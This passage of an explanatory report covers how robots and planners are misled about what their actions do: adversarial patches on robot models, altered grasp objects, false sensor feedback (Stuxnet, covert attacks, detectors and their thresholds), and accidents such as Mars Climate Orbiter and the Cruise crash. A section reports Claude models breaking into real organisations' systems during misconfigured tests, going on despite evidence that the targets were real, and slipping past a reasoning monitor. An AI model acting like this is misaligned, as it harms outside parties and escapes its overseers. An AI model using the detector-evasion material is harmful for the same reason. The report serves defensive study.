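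A smaller experiment tests the mechanism more directly. At 400 points in simulated runs of a newer model, OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers changed only the direction of the command, keeping its size and the robot's posture fixed. On the Spatial suite, the average error was 24.9 degrees for hard directions, 15.3 for easy ones and 14.6 for random ones. The hard directions therefore matter, but simply reversing the recorded expert's movement produced an error of 22.7 degrees. An arm in motion can't reverse at once, so some of the error under attack may come from abrupt changes of direction, which a cruder attack would also cause.

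Two newer VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀, were more robust to ExecGap and still succeeded in 47% to 72% of runs, depending on the suite. The older attacks lowered their success rates about as much as ExecGap did, while a random patch lowered them by 2 to 8 percentage points. ExecGap also transferred to tasks that weren't used to design the patch, where it raised OpenVLA's direction error by 6 to 8 degrees.

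Tang and colleagues then printed the patch, laid it on a table in front of real robots, and ran 50 trials with the patch and 50 without it for each combination of robot and model.

| Robot and model | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Kinova Jaco2, OpenVLA | 64% | 28% |
| ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro, OpenVLA | 74% | 36% |
| ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro, π₀ | 86% | 48% |

Unlike the two attacks on world-action models, this one worked in a physical scene. A conspicuous square on a table is quite a different threat from an unobtrusive change to a camera feed, and a person could remove the square. The trials measured only success and did not compare the patch with an older attack or a random patch. They show that a printed pattern can disrupt a real robot, but not that it does so because the arm executes its commands badly. The patch may have produced wrong commands that the arm carried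 out correctly.

### Objects shaped to slip

A grasp can also fail when the hand goes exactly where the software sends it, because the object does not behave as the planner predicted. The planner predicts that the object will rise with the hand once the gripper closes, but a small change in the object's shape can make that prediction wrong.

In *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of taking an object and generating a similar one that is much harder for a particular grasp planner to pick up. They targeted the planner Dex-Net 1.0. Two of their three methods shifted points on opposite faces of the object, where a two-jawed gripper would take hold. The third used a neural network and a version of the cross-entropy method to search for bad shapes instead of good plans. The measure of graspability fell by 11% to 36%, depending on the method and the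 type of object. The team also 3D-printed some of the objects and confirmed in physical tests that they were harder to grasp.

These objects were meant to be hard to hold from any angle. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *AdvGrasp* that this aim often leads to strange, conspicuous shapes. They tried the easier task of defeating one particular grasp with a subtler change in shape.

A finger can resist a sliding force of at most μ times the force with which it presses, where μ is the coefficient of friction. In the simulations, μ was 0.6 and the objects weighed 1 kg. Two fingers pressing squarely on opposite sides each have to support half the weight, about 4.9 N, so each must press with at least 4.9/0.6, or 8.2 N. They must press harder if the centre of mass isn't between them, because friction must then also stop the object from twisting. Tilting the surfaces under the fingers also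 makes the grip less secure, just as a wedge can slide out when squeezed. *AdvGrasp* changes an object's shape to shift its centre of mass and tilt the surfaces where the fingers press, while keeping the overall surface smooth.

The team took 20 everyday objects, including a soup can, a banana and a bottle of shampoo, and generated 15 grasps for each, ten with two fingers and five with three. They kept only the grasps that lifted the original object in simulation, then tried them on the altered version. The force figures below are averages calculated from the paper's per-object results.

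| | Two fingers, original | Two fingers, altered | Three fingers, original | Three fingers, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest grip force that lifts 1 kg | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 11.8 N | 19.9 N |
| Largest outside push the grasp withstands | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 43.0 N | 27.4 N |

Results varied widely between objects. The force needed to hold a strawberry rose from 8.3 N, close to the theoretical minimum, to 33.2 N. The largest push that a two-fingered grasp on a computer mouse could withstand fell from 25 N to 1 N. But with two fingers, six of the 20 altered objects needed less force than the originals, and the toy aeroplane needed only half as much.

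For a physical test, the researchers 3D-printed the original and altered versions of two of the objects and filled them with lead balls to bring each up to 1 kg. At 20 N, a real two-fingered gripper lifted the original soup can and dropped the altered one. At 30 N, the same happened with the other object. The soup can result is consistent with the simulation, in which the can needed 16.2 N before the change and 32.0 N after it. By these figures, a 40 N grip would have held both cans, but squeezing harder is not an easy fix for fragile objects such as eggs or paper cups.

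The tests also keep the grasp fixed. A robot that looked at the altered object and planned again might choose a better grasp, provided it could tell that the old one had become bad. Wang, Han and colleagues gave the altered objects and their grasps to PointNetGPD, a common type of neural network that classifies grasps as good or bad. A physics simulation classified most of these grasps as bad, but PointNetGPD did not. It judges a grasp by the shape of the object near the fingers, so it can't detect that the centre of mass has moved. It would presumably also approve a grasp on a carton whose contents had slid to one end during delivery.

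## How can false feedback hide what an action did?

A robot that strays from its intended path can usually correct itself, because its sensors measure where it went. Someone who can falsify those measurements can hide an effect mismatch from the robot or create one.

Suppose a robot arm has to move its hand 10 cm. Its controller uses a feedback loop: encoders measure how far each joint has turned to report the hand's position, and the controller drives the motors until the reported distance is 10 cm. If someone falsifies the readings so that a movement of 13 cm shows up as 10 cm, the controller stops the motors 3 cm too late, and the same false reading that caused the error also hides it.

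Many control systems check for faults and attacks with a residual, which here is the measured result minus the predicted one. The model predicts 10 cm and the encoders report 10 cm, so the residual is zero. In the notation of the first section, a monitor should compare M(*s*,*a*) with T(*s*,*a*), but it has only a report of T(*s*,*a*). If an independent camera measures the movement as 13 cm, the residual is 3 cm, which exposes the problem unless the attacker can also alter the camera's reading.

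Even without a camera, an attacker may have to falsify several readings at once. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, give the example of an electric motor that reports its speed and torque. The motor can produce only so much torque at any speed, so if a false speed is incompatible with the true torque, the attacker has to change both.

Sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so residuals are rarely zero, and a detector raises an alarm only above some threshold. Suppose the arm's usual residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the detector makes 100 independent checks a second. A threshold of 3 mm in either direction would produce about 970 false alarms an hour. A threshold of 5 mm would produce about one every five hours, but someone who controls the readings could then hold the residual at 4 mm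 indefinitely. Some detectors add up residuals over time to catch small, persistent deviations, but they also need thresholds.

Anand and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it never triggers the alarm. In one of their simulations, an operator controls seven connected water tanks by measuring the level in the first. The attacker attacked the pumps but did not falsify any reading. The attack kept the detector's signal for the first tank below its threshold while the level in the sixth tank, the one the operator cared about, moved far from its target.

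### Replayed readings and Stuxnet

An easy way to produce believable false readings is to record genuine ones and play them back. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin gas at high speed to separate uranium isotopes. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* describes the worm's final goal as reprogramming industrial controllers and hiding the changes from the equipment's operators.

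According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The control room and its alarm software received normal readings while the centrifuges ran so fast that they tore themselves apart.

Stuxnet contained two attacks, however. Ralph Langner's 2013 technical analysis, *To kill a centrifuge*, describes an earlier, more complex attack that was meant to damage the centrifuges' rotors through excess pressure, and a later, simpler one that manipulated their speed. The earlier attack targeted the protection system that kept the Iranian plant producing when centrifuges broke, which they often did. *Dynamic Watermarking* links the 21-second loop to the speed attack, but its account is secondhand and therefore weak evidence about which attack used the loop.

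In its announcement of the analysis, *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), the company claims that nobody would ever have discovered the earlier attack without the later one. This claim can't be tested, but the plant's unreliability plausibly helped to hide the sabotage. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than they expected even for a centrifuge model that often failed. They considered Stuxnet a possible but unproven cause.

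An attacker can carry out a replay attack without a model of the plant. They need to be able to read the sensor data and replace it with earlier recordings, and they need some way to cause damage, such as adding their own commands. The recordings are convincing because a plant in a steady state produces much the same readings all day. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) points out that old readings from such a plant have the right statistics and can get past ordinary detectors.

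But replaying old readings doesn't always hide an attack. The survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, shows that the outcome depends on how the controller's estimate of the plant responds to those readings. If the estimate's errors die out, the detector eventually raises alarms no more often than it would without an attack, but if they grow, the detection rate rises to 100%.

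### Watermarking

A recording of past measurements can't reflect commands sent after it was made. Watermarking therefore adds small random changes to the commands and checks whether their effects appear in the measurements.

Suppose the arm repeats its 10 cm movement many times, and the software randomly adds or subtracts 0.2 mm each time. The software then multiplies each change by how far the corresponding reading deviates from 10 cm, and averages the products. If the readings are genuine, the average should be about 0.04 mm² (0.2 × 0.2). If they are replayed from a recording, it should be about zero, because any random changes in the recording are unrelated to the current ones. With sensor noise of 0.5 mm, it takes about 100 movements for the difference between these two averages to reach four times the random error in the average from genuine readings. If the changes are only 0.1 mm,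 it takes about 400.

Larger changes expose a replay sooner, but they make the arm less accurate. Liu and colleagues give the cost for a controller designed to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. For a system with one command and one state variable, the watermark increases this sum by (*v* + *b*²*s*)*q* per step, where

- *q* is the variance of the random changes;
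- *v* is the weight on control effort;
- *b* is how strongly a command affects the state;
- *s* is the long-run cost of disturbing the state.

The average rise in the detector's signal during a replay is also proportional to *q*, so doubling it doubles the cost.

A watermark works only if the attacker doesn't know it and can't control the parts that add and check it. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, the actuator adds a random signal unknown to the sensor, so a malicious sensor can't distort its reports much without being detected. Stuxnet reprogrammed the controllers, so a watermark that those controllers generated and checked would probably have been useless.

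Another kind of watermark avoids the loss of accuracy by changing the sensor readings in transit instead of the commands. Each sensor's output passes through a filter, and the controller reverses the filtering when the data arrive, so the arm moves exactly as it would without the watermark. The watermark protects the data only after they leave the sensor, so it wouldn't help against someone who moves the sensor or physically manipulates what it measures.

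### Covert attacks

An attacker with a good model of the plant can subtract the effect of the attack from the genuine readings instead of replaying old ones. Suppose the software commands 10 cm and the attacker secretly adds 3 cm. The hand moves 13 cm, and the attacker subtracts 3 cm from the reading, so the software receives 10 cm. If a watermark changes the command to 10.02 cm, the hand moves 13.02 cm and the software receives 10.02 cm, so the watermark appears in the reading just as it would without the attack.

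Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, worked out when false feedback can hide an attacker's commands. The attacker needs access to the commands and the readings, and a model of how the plant responds to commands. The plant must be linear, so that the effects of the controller's commands and the attacker's add up, and its behaviour must not change over time. The attacker doesn't need to know how the controller works. If the attacker's model is exact, the controller's readings contain the same noise, disturbances and responses to test signals as they would without an attack. In practice the model only has to be about as accurate as the one the controller's designer relied on.

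Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals with remotely operated gates. The attacker lowered the water in the first canal by 10 cm and kept it 10 cm below the operator's target, even when the operator raised the target by 30 cm. The operator's readings showed the water at the intended level. The largest sign of the attack that the operator could see was a 3 cm deviation in the second canal, which lasted ten minutes when the attack began. Smith expected noise and small changes in flow to hide this deviation, although the flow disturbance in his simulation moved the first canal by only about 2 cm.

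An attacker may not find it hard to get a model of the system. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a noise-free simulation, an attacker could learn what it needed to know about a motor's behaviour from intercepted data. An attacker can also choose false observations to fit what a learning agent expects, as a later section explains.

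### When the readings contain no evidence

Replay and covert attacks are special cases of a more general condition. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a linear system and an attacker who knows everything about it, including its exact state at every moment. Let *y*(*x*, *u*, *t*) be the readings at time *t* when the system starts in state *x* and the attacker's interference is *u*. The attack is undetectable from the readings if, for some starting states *x*₁ and *x*₂,

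*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*.

The readings under attack are ones the system could have produced without the attack, perhaps from a different starting state. No monitor that has only these readings can distinguish the two cases.

An attack can meet this condition without falsifying anything. If a robot measures the height of the glass in its hand but not the tilt, an attack that only tilts the glass produces the same readings as an ordinary lift. Pasqualetti and colleagues represent faults such as leaks, failed pumps and broken sensors with the same term *u*, so the readings wouldn't reveal a stuck wrist that spills the drink either.

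They also prove that watermarking, which adds secret test signals to the commands, doesn't remove any of these undetectable attacks. In a linear system, the test signal adds the same amount to the sensor readings with or without the attack. Watermarking does expose replays, because the recording contains the response to an old signal. But replay is not the worst case, so a watermark's success against it is weak evidence of protection against a well-informed attacker.

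| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | No model, only a recording of normal readings | The readings, and a way to cause harm | A watermark or an independent sensor |
| Covert attack | How the plant responds to commands | Commands and readings | A sensor the attacker can't alter |
| Imitating the system's own behaviour | Everything, in the worst-case analysis | Depends on the system | A sensor that measures what the others miss |

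These results depend on which sensors a system has and which parts the attacker can reach. Monitors that check how successive readings relate can detect many attacks that a comparison of simultaneous readings would miss. In a standard model of a power network, Anand and colleagues calculated how many additional actuators an attacker targeting one generator would need to control to leave no trace in the measurements. The number ranged from two to six, depending on the generator, so the operator could start by protecting the most exposed generator.

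### Calibration and the operator's display

False feedback can also originate inside a robot's controller. The attacks in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta and colleagues, 2017) include altering the calibration and showing the operator a false state.

Calibration data tell the controller how to convert an encoder's reading into a joint angle. If someone shifts the shoulder's stored zero position by one degree, the hand of an arm with a one-metre reach will be about 1.7 cm from its calculated position. The encoder and its signal are intact, but the prediction and the measurement both use the wrong zero position, so the residual between them remains zero. A camera or a measurement against a fixed object would reveal the error.

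A false display misleads the person instead of the software. If the screen shows a robot as stopped when it is actually ready to move, a worker may reach into its path. The worker is now the planner who is wrong about what an action does, since reaching in would have been safe if the display had been right. A safety layer that cuts the power independently of the controller could still prevent an injury.

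### Three studies of a surgical robot

Research on RAVEN II, an experimental surgical robot, has moved from attacks on commands to attacks on feedback. A surgeon controls its two arms from a console, which may be far away, and receives video and sometimes touch feedback.

*To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker on the network could take over a surgical robot so that it ignored the surgeon's commands. The attacker could also trigger its emergency stop repeatedly, which made surgery impossible. The stop is meant to protect patients from dangerous movements, but a patient can also be harmed if an operation can't continue.

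The team asked students to move rubber blocks between pegs with the robot. In one test with five participants, the researchers altered the commands on their way to the robot. Everyone finished the task, and participants adjusted within about one and a half seconds, even when the attack completely inverted the arms' movements. The participants knew an attack might occur, and they presumably adapted so quickly because they could still see what the robot was really doing.

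Bonaci and colleagues also described attacks that leave the commands alone and alter only the video or touch feedback. A surgeon could injure the patient by responding correctly to a false picture. They expected such attacks to be harder to detect, but also harder to carry out because of the amount of data involved. Their experiments concentrated on commands and delays, so they didn't measure how well a surgeon would cope with false feedback.

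Encrypting the data added about 3 MB of memory use and no noticeable load on the processor of an ordinary computer. Bonaci and colleagues doubted that encrypting all the video would be practical, but recommended authenticating every message so that the robot never accepts one from an outsider. This would stop many of the attacks they tested, but not an attack from inside the surgeon's console or the robot.

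*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) dealt with attacks inside the control system, using a detector that checks each command just before it reaches the motors. According to *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze et al., 2026), the detector uses a model of the motors and joints to predict the robot's next state, and raises an alarm if the predicted change is too large. It therefore checks Safe(M(*s*,*a*)) before the action, and can prevent harm that a residual would reveal only afterwards.

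However, Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods can't detect false data on the return path from the robot to the controller. If the sensors report the wrong position, the detector may predict the effect of the right command from the wrong starting point.

Zhang and colleagues therefore studied falsified position reports as well as altered commands. They added the attacks afterwards to recordings from a real RAVEN II whose joints also had precise external encoders, so no robot moved under attack. Their main detector is a neural network that takes as input 0.227-second windows of the robot's reported positions and motor torques.

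They defined the smallest detectable deviation as the size at which an attacked window gets a higher suspicion score than a normal one in 90% of random pairs. For falsified positions, it was 0.142 mm at the instrument's tip for a sudden jump and 1.30 mm for a gradual shift within the window. For random noise, it was 0.031 mm (root mean square). Zhang and colleagues took 1 mm as the largest clinically acceptable error, so by this measure a gradual shift could exceed the limit without detection.

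Ranking pairs of windows is much easier than monitoring an operation because it doesn't require a threshold. The detector makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour. The researchers found no detectable size for any of the three patterns when they fixed the false alarm rate in advance. The abstract's claim that the monitor can detect sudden jumps well below 1 mm holds only for the ranking test.

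Two simpler residuals detected different attacks. The first compares the reported movement with the motor torque. By the same ranking measure, it detected falsified positions from 0.81 mm upwards, but not altered torques. The second compares the reported position with the target, and detected altered torques from 0.53 mm but altered targets only from 2.85 mm. An altered target is hard to detect this way because the arm follows it. Better motor control makes the attack harder still to detect, since the arm reaches the false target sooner.

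The recordings come from a robot under human control, where a surgeon watching accurate video could notice an arm in the wrong place. An autonomous robot would act directly on the false readings. If they wrongly placed the instrument 2 mm too far left, the robot would move it 2 mm to the right, out of its correct position. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a monitor predicting the readings would gain only three to ten frames of warning before a gradual attack became large enough to detect, and none for a sudden jump.

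A deviation can also build up too slowly for the detector to register. In one recording without an attack, the robot carried a 500 g load for six hours, and the reported position of one joint drifted 0.8 degrees from the external encoder's reading because the cables that move the joints stretch under load. The drift in each window was about 0.000008 degrees, far below the normal variation.

To separate such drift from a slow attack, Zhang and colleagues compared the joint's error with the readings of two other motors sensitive to the same cable stretch. The comparison could detect a position falsified by as little as 0.65 mm, but it needs the external encoder, and they validated it on only one joint. An attacker could evade it by altering both sets of readings consistently, which would require knowing the relation between them only to within about 10%.

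## What do accidents without an attacker show?

RAVEN II's cables stretched and made a position reading wrong, although nobody was trying to deceive the robot. Similar faults have destroyed a spacecraft, injured a pedestrian and helped AI agents break into real companies' computers. Official investigations and the operators' own reports describe what the planner predicted in each case, where it went wrong and which check would have caught the error.

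### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to observe the Martian weather and relay messages from a lander. Sunlight pressing on the craft's lopsided solar array tended to turn it, and flywheels countered this to keep it pointing the right way. When the flywheels neared their limit, small thrusters fired so that the flywheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course, so the navigators on Earth needed to know how hard it had pushed.

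NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to the ground software that calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each thruster firing. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software gave pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the ground software recorded a firing of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second. The navigation software therefore underestimated every push by more than three quarters. The spacecraft's own computer made the same calculation in the right units.

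Each firing added only a small error, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the errors added up over nine months. Engineers had planned to flip the craft every day to cancel the effect of the sunlight, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

Tracking from Earth measures the craft's actual motion, but it missed most of the error. Doppler tracking measures speed only along the line between the craft and the Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. Similarly, the attack on the glass in the previous section stayed hidden because the tilt was not measured.

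Some of the error was visible. Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months, but within a week of receiving usable files in April 1999, the navigators could see that the files underestimated the thruster firings. They tried to resolve the conflict by email instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies. As the craft approached Mars, estimates based on Doppler data alone consistently put its path closer to the planet than other estimates did, and nobody resolved that discrepancy either.

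The last planned course correction, on 15 September, was meant to bring the craft to within 226 km of the surface at its first closest approach. The estimates then fell:

| When the navigators made the estimate | Lowest altitude at first approach |
|---|---|
| Planning the last correction | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | as low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

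The craft could survive at altitudes down to about 80 km. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency correction that might have raised its path. But they had not prepared the analysis or the procedures, and the arrival sequence already running on board left no time. On 23 September the craft's signal disappeared behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never returned. The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies four days later, and the unit error was found two days after that.

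The thrusters did what the software commanded, but the navigators' action model, their account of what a firing does, was wrong. That error made their estimate of the craft's position wrong too, so they computed the last correction for a path the craft wasn't on. The predicted altitude of 226 km passed the safety check, but the actual 57 km would not have.

Two fairly easy checks could have caught this. One was to test the ground software from end to end against its written specification, which apparently nobody did. The other was to compare the tracking data with the velocity changes that the craft calculated and sent to Earth. NASA thinks an early comparison might have uncovered the error, but the navigators didn't know until long after launch that the craft was sending those figures.

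### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the root cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from Exponent's review and a law firm's report.

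The taxi had barely begun to brake when its front bumper struck the woman at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped less than two seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously hurt but survived.

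Pulling over would have been reasonable in the situation the software had inferred. The mismatch came from the feedback, because the car's record of what the collision had done was wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

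The car had plenty of evidence that she was there. It had tracked her for more than half a minute when it began to lose her, two seconds before the impact. Its own body then blocked much of the view of its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the crash is an example of a hazard without a malfunction, which a later section on safety standards covers.

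A form of execution monitoring eventually stopped the car. Her body resisted its movement, so a front wheel spun, and the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The car detected that it wasn't moving as commanded, but not why, and it came to rest almost nine seconds after the first impact.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. A short wait for the remote staff might have been enough. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. A stopped car blocks traffic, however, and Koopman suggests that public anger over earlier stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged a design that moved at once.

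There were earlier chances as well. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not consider that possibility. When she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, immediate braking would still have avoided contact, but the taxi did not send its braking command until about half a second later.

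These details come from two reports that Cruise commissioned, and Exponent's is heavily redacted in places. Koopman recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### AI agents in misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

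The operators mistakenly expected each test to affect nothing outside it, and neither company knew that the connection was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The operators also wrote their false assumption into the prompt, so the models got the error from the task description.

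It is harder to tell whether the models mispredicted the effects of their own actions. Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong because it had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now found biased reasoning and recklessness, to degrees that varied by model.

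The best evidence for an effect mismatch comes from an internal research model. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a full replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's application, expecting to harm nobody. When it noticed that the machine it had compromised had no connection to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Even in this case, the mismatch only partly explains the attack. Most of the evidence the model had gathered pointed to the real internet, and when researchers re-ran it from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

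Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company. The fictional target had the same name, so the model assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. This was a mistake about permission, and the account doesn't show that the model was also wrong about what its actions would do. The prompt set no limits on where to look. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

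Claude Mythos 5 is the most difficult case. It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly classified only 1% that way. The household planners in CAPSafe showed a similar gap.

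The researchers also re-ran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to publishing the package, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. It is therefore doubtful that this was exploitation, since the model might have gone ahead even if it had foreseen the harm. It gave up its original route to publication only when it was told outright in a message that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. A false belief may have contributed to the behaviour, but doesn't explain it by itself.

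The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has not yet examined the incident closely enough to say what the model took its targets to be.

The most direct check would have been to confirm before each run that the environment had no internet connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to do this. It also asks them to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents tend to look elsewhere when the intended target is offline. In two of the first three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target before it turned to a real one.

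Another new rule is that partners should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the claim that the model has no access becomes false, and a model that notices this has to work out what else in the prompt is wrong. The instruction still applies when the connection is open.

Monitoring would also have helped, depending on the monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Another monitor, which reads the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. A residual computed from a wrong calibration has the same problem, because it contains the error it is meant to detect.

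The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that an incident in April went undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident went undetected until August.

### How faults differ from attacks

Nobody chose the direction of the orbiter's error. If the thrusters had happened to push the other way, the same unit mistake would have brought the craft in too high instead of too low. An attacker would have chosen the dangerous direction, so statistics of the kind that Tenenberg and Weber proposed are more useful against faults than against attackers.

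A fault also doesn't adapt to a check. If the navigators had compared the ground file with the craft's own figures, the two would have disagreed at every firing, and the unit error would not have altered the craft's figures to match the file. The covert attacker of the previous section does alter data to match. A simple comparison of two sources can therefore work well against faults even if an attacker could easily defeat it. The comparison still has to measure the right thing, as the Doppler data showed.

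Faults can be worse than attacks in one respect, because every copy of a system may have the same fault. A month after the collision, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Suppose a car encounters the situation that triggers a fault once in 500 years of driving. The owner of one car would almost certainly never see it, but a fleet of 950 in constant use would encounter it about twice a year, and every car would be liable to respond in the same wrong way. Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet running by calling the collision "extremely rare", but that is weak reassurance when all the cars share the fault.

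The orbiter's error might have recurred as well. NASA published its findings in November 1999, just over three weeks before Mars Polar Lander was due to land. The same contractor had built the lander and the same project was operating it, so the board recommended checking the lander's units and models of small forces. One correction can protect every copy that shares a fault, but an attacker who is blocked one way can look for another.

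The security tests don't fit neatly on either side. The open connection was an ordinary fault that did no harm by itself. But the models had been told to find a way to a target, and Anthropic notes that such tests reward persistence in working around obstacles and run many thousands of times. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company because each encountered the same open connection and the same coincidence of names. An error that might go unused for years on an office network is much more likely to cause harm when a capable agent is searching for a way through, so its past accident rate would be a poor guide to the risk.

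## When does deceiving a planner succeed, in theory?

Deliberate deception can fail if the planner learns the truth too early, whereas a fault stays the same whether or not anyone notices it. Researchers have used game theory to find out when a deceiver can still win, at least in simple cases.

### Players in different games

In a textbook game, all players have the same rules and the same list of possible moves. *Toward a Theory of Hypergames* (Bennett, 1977) dropped this requirement. In a hypergame, the players hold different beliefs about which game they are playing, so the analyst writes down a separate game for each player. When a malicious relative swaps the bottle, serving the drink can hurt someone in the relative's game but not in the robot's. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) lists a study by Bennett and Dando of the fall of France among the theory's applications.

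An older way to model ignorance is the Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Each player has a type, which may determine the player's available moves. The other players don't know the type, but they all know which types are possible, and they normally start from the same probabilities. In a Bayesian game, the robot could give poison a one-in-a-million chance and raise that estimate if the drink smelled odd, but it couldn't be unaware that someone might tamper with a bottle. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) points out that hypergames don't need a shared list of types. They can therefore represent a player who has never thought of a possibility, and deceivers often rely on that kind of unawareness.

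*Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) describes the levels of hypergames. At level 0, every player sees the true game. At level 1, at least one player is wrong about the game and nobody realises it. At level 2, one player knows about the other's mistake and can take it into account when planning.

### A game with four states

Kulkarni and Fu study an attacker with a secret move. In their smallest example, the attacker wants to reach the state *s*₀ and the defender wants to prevent it. Play starts at *s*₂.

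| State | Whose turn | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₂ | Defender | *b*₁ leads to *s*₁, *b*₂ leads to *s*₃ |
| *s*₃ | Attacker | *a*₁ and *a*₂ both lead back to *s*₂ |
| *s*₁ | Attacker | *a*₁ leads to *s*₀, *a*₂ does not |
| *s*₀ | – | The attacker has won |

A defender who knows all the moves should always choose *b*₂. Play then alternates between *s*₂ and *s*₃ forever, and the attacker never wins.

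Now suppose the defender doesn't know that the attacker has *a*₁. In the defender's version of the game nothing leads to *s*₀, so *b*₁ and *b*₂ look equally safe. The attacker has to wait until the defender happens to choose *b*₁. At *s*₃ both of the attacker's moves lead back to *s*₂, but using *a*₁ there would reveal it, and the defender would never choose *b*₁ again. So the attacker plays *a*₂ whenever the game reaches *s*₃, and uses *a*₁ only at *s*₁, where it wins the game immediately.

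The defender correctly expects *b*₁ to lead to *s*₁ but is wrong about what the attacker can do from there. The robot in *The Naked Sun* made the same sort of mistake when it handed over its arm.

### Winning for certain and winning with probability one

If the defender chooses *b*₁ with probability *p* on each visit to *s*₂, the chance that the attacker has won after *n* visits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one half, this is 99.9% after ten visits. When *p* is 1%, it takes 459 visits to reach 99%. In both cases the chance approaches one as play continues, but the attacker can't guarantee a win by any particular move, because the defender could keep choosing *b*₂ forever.

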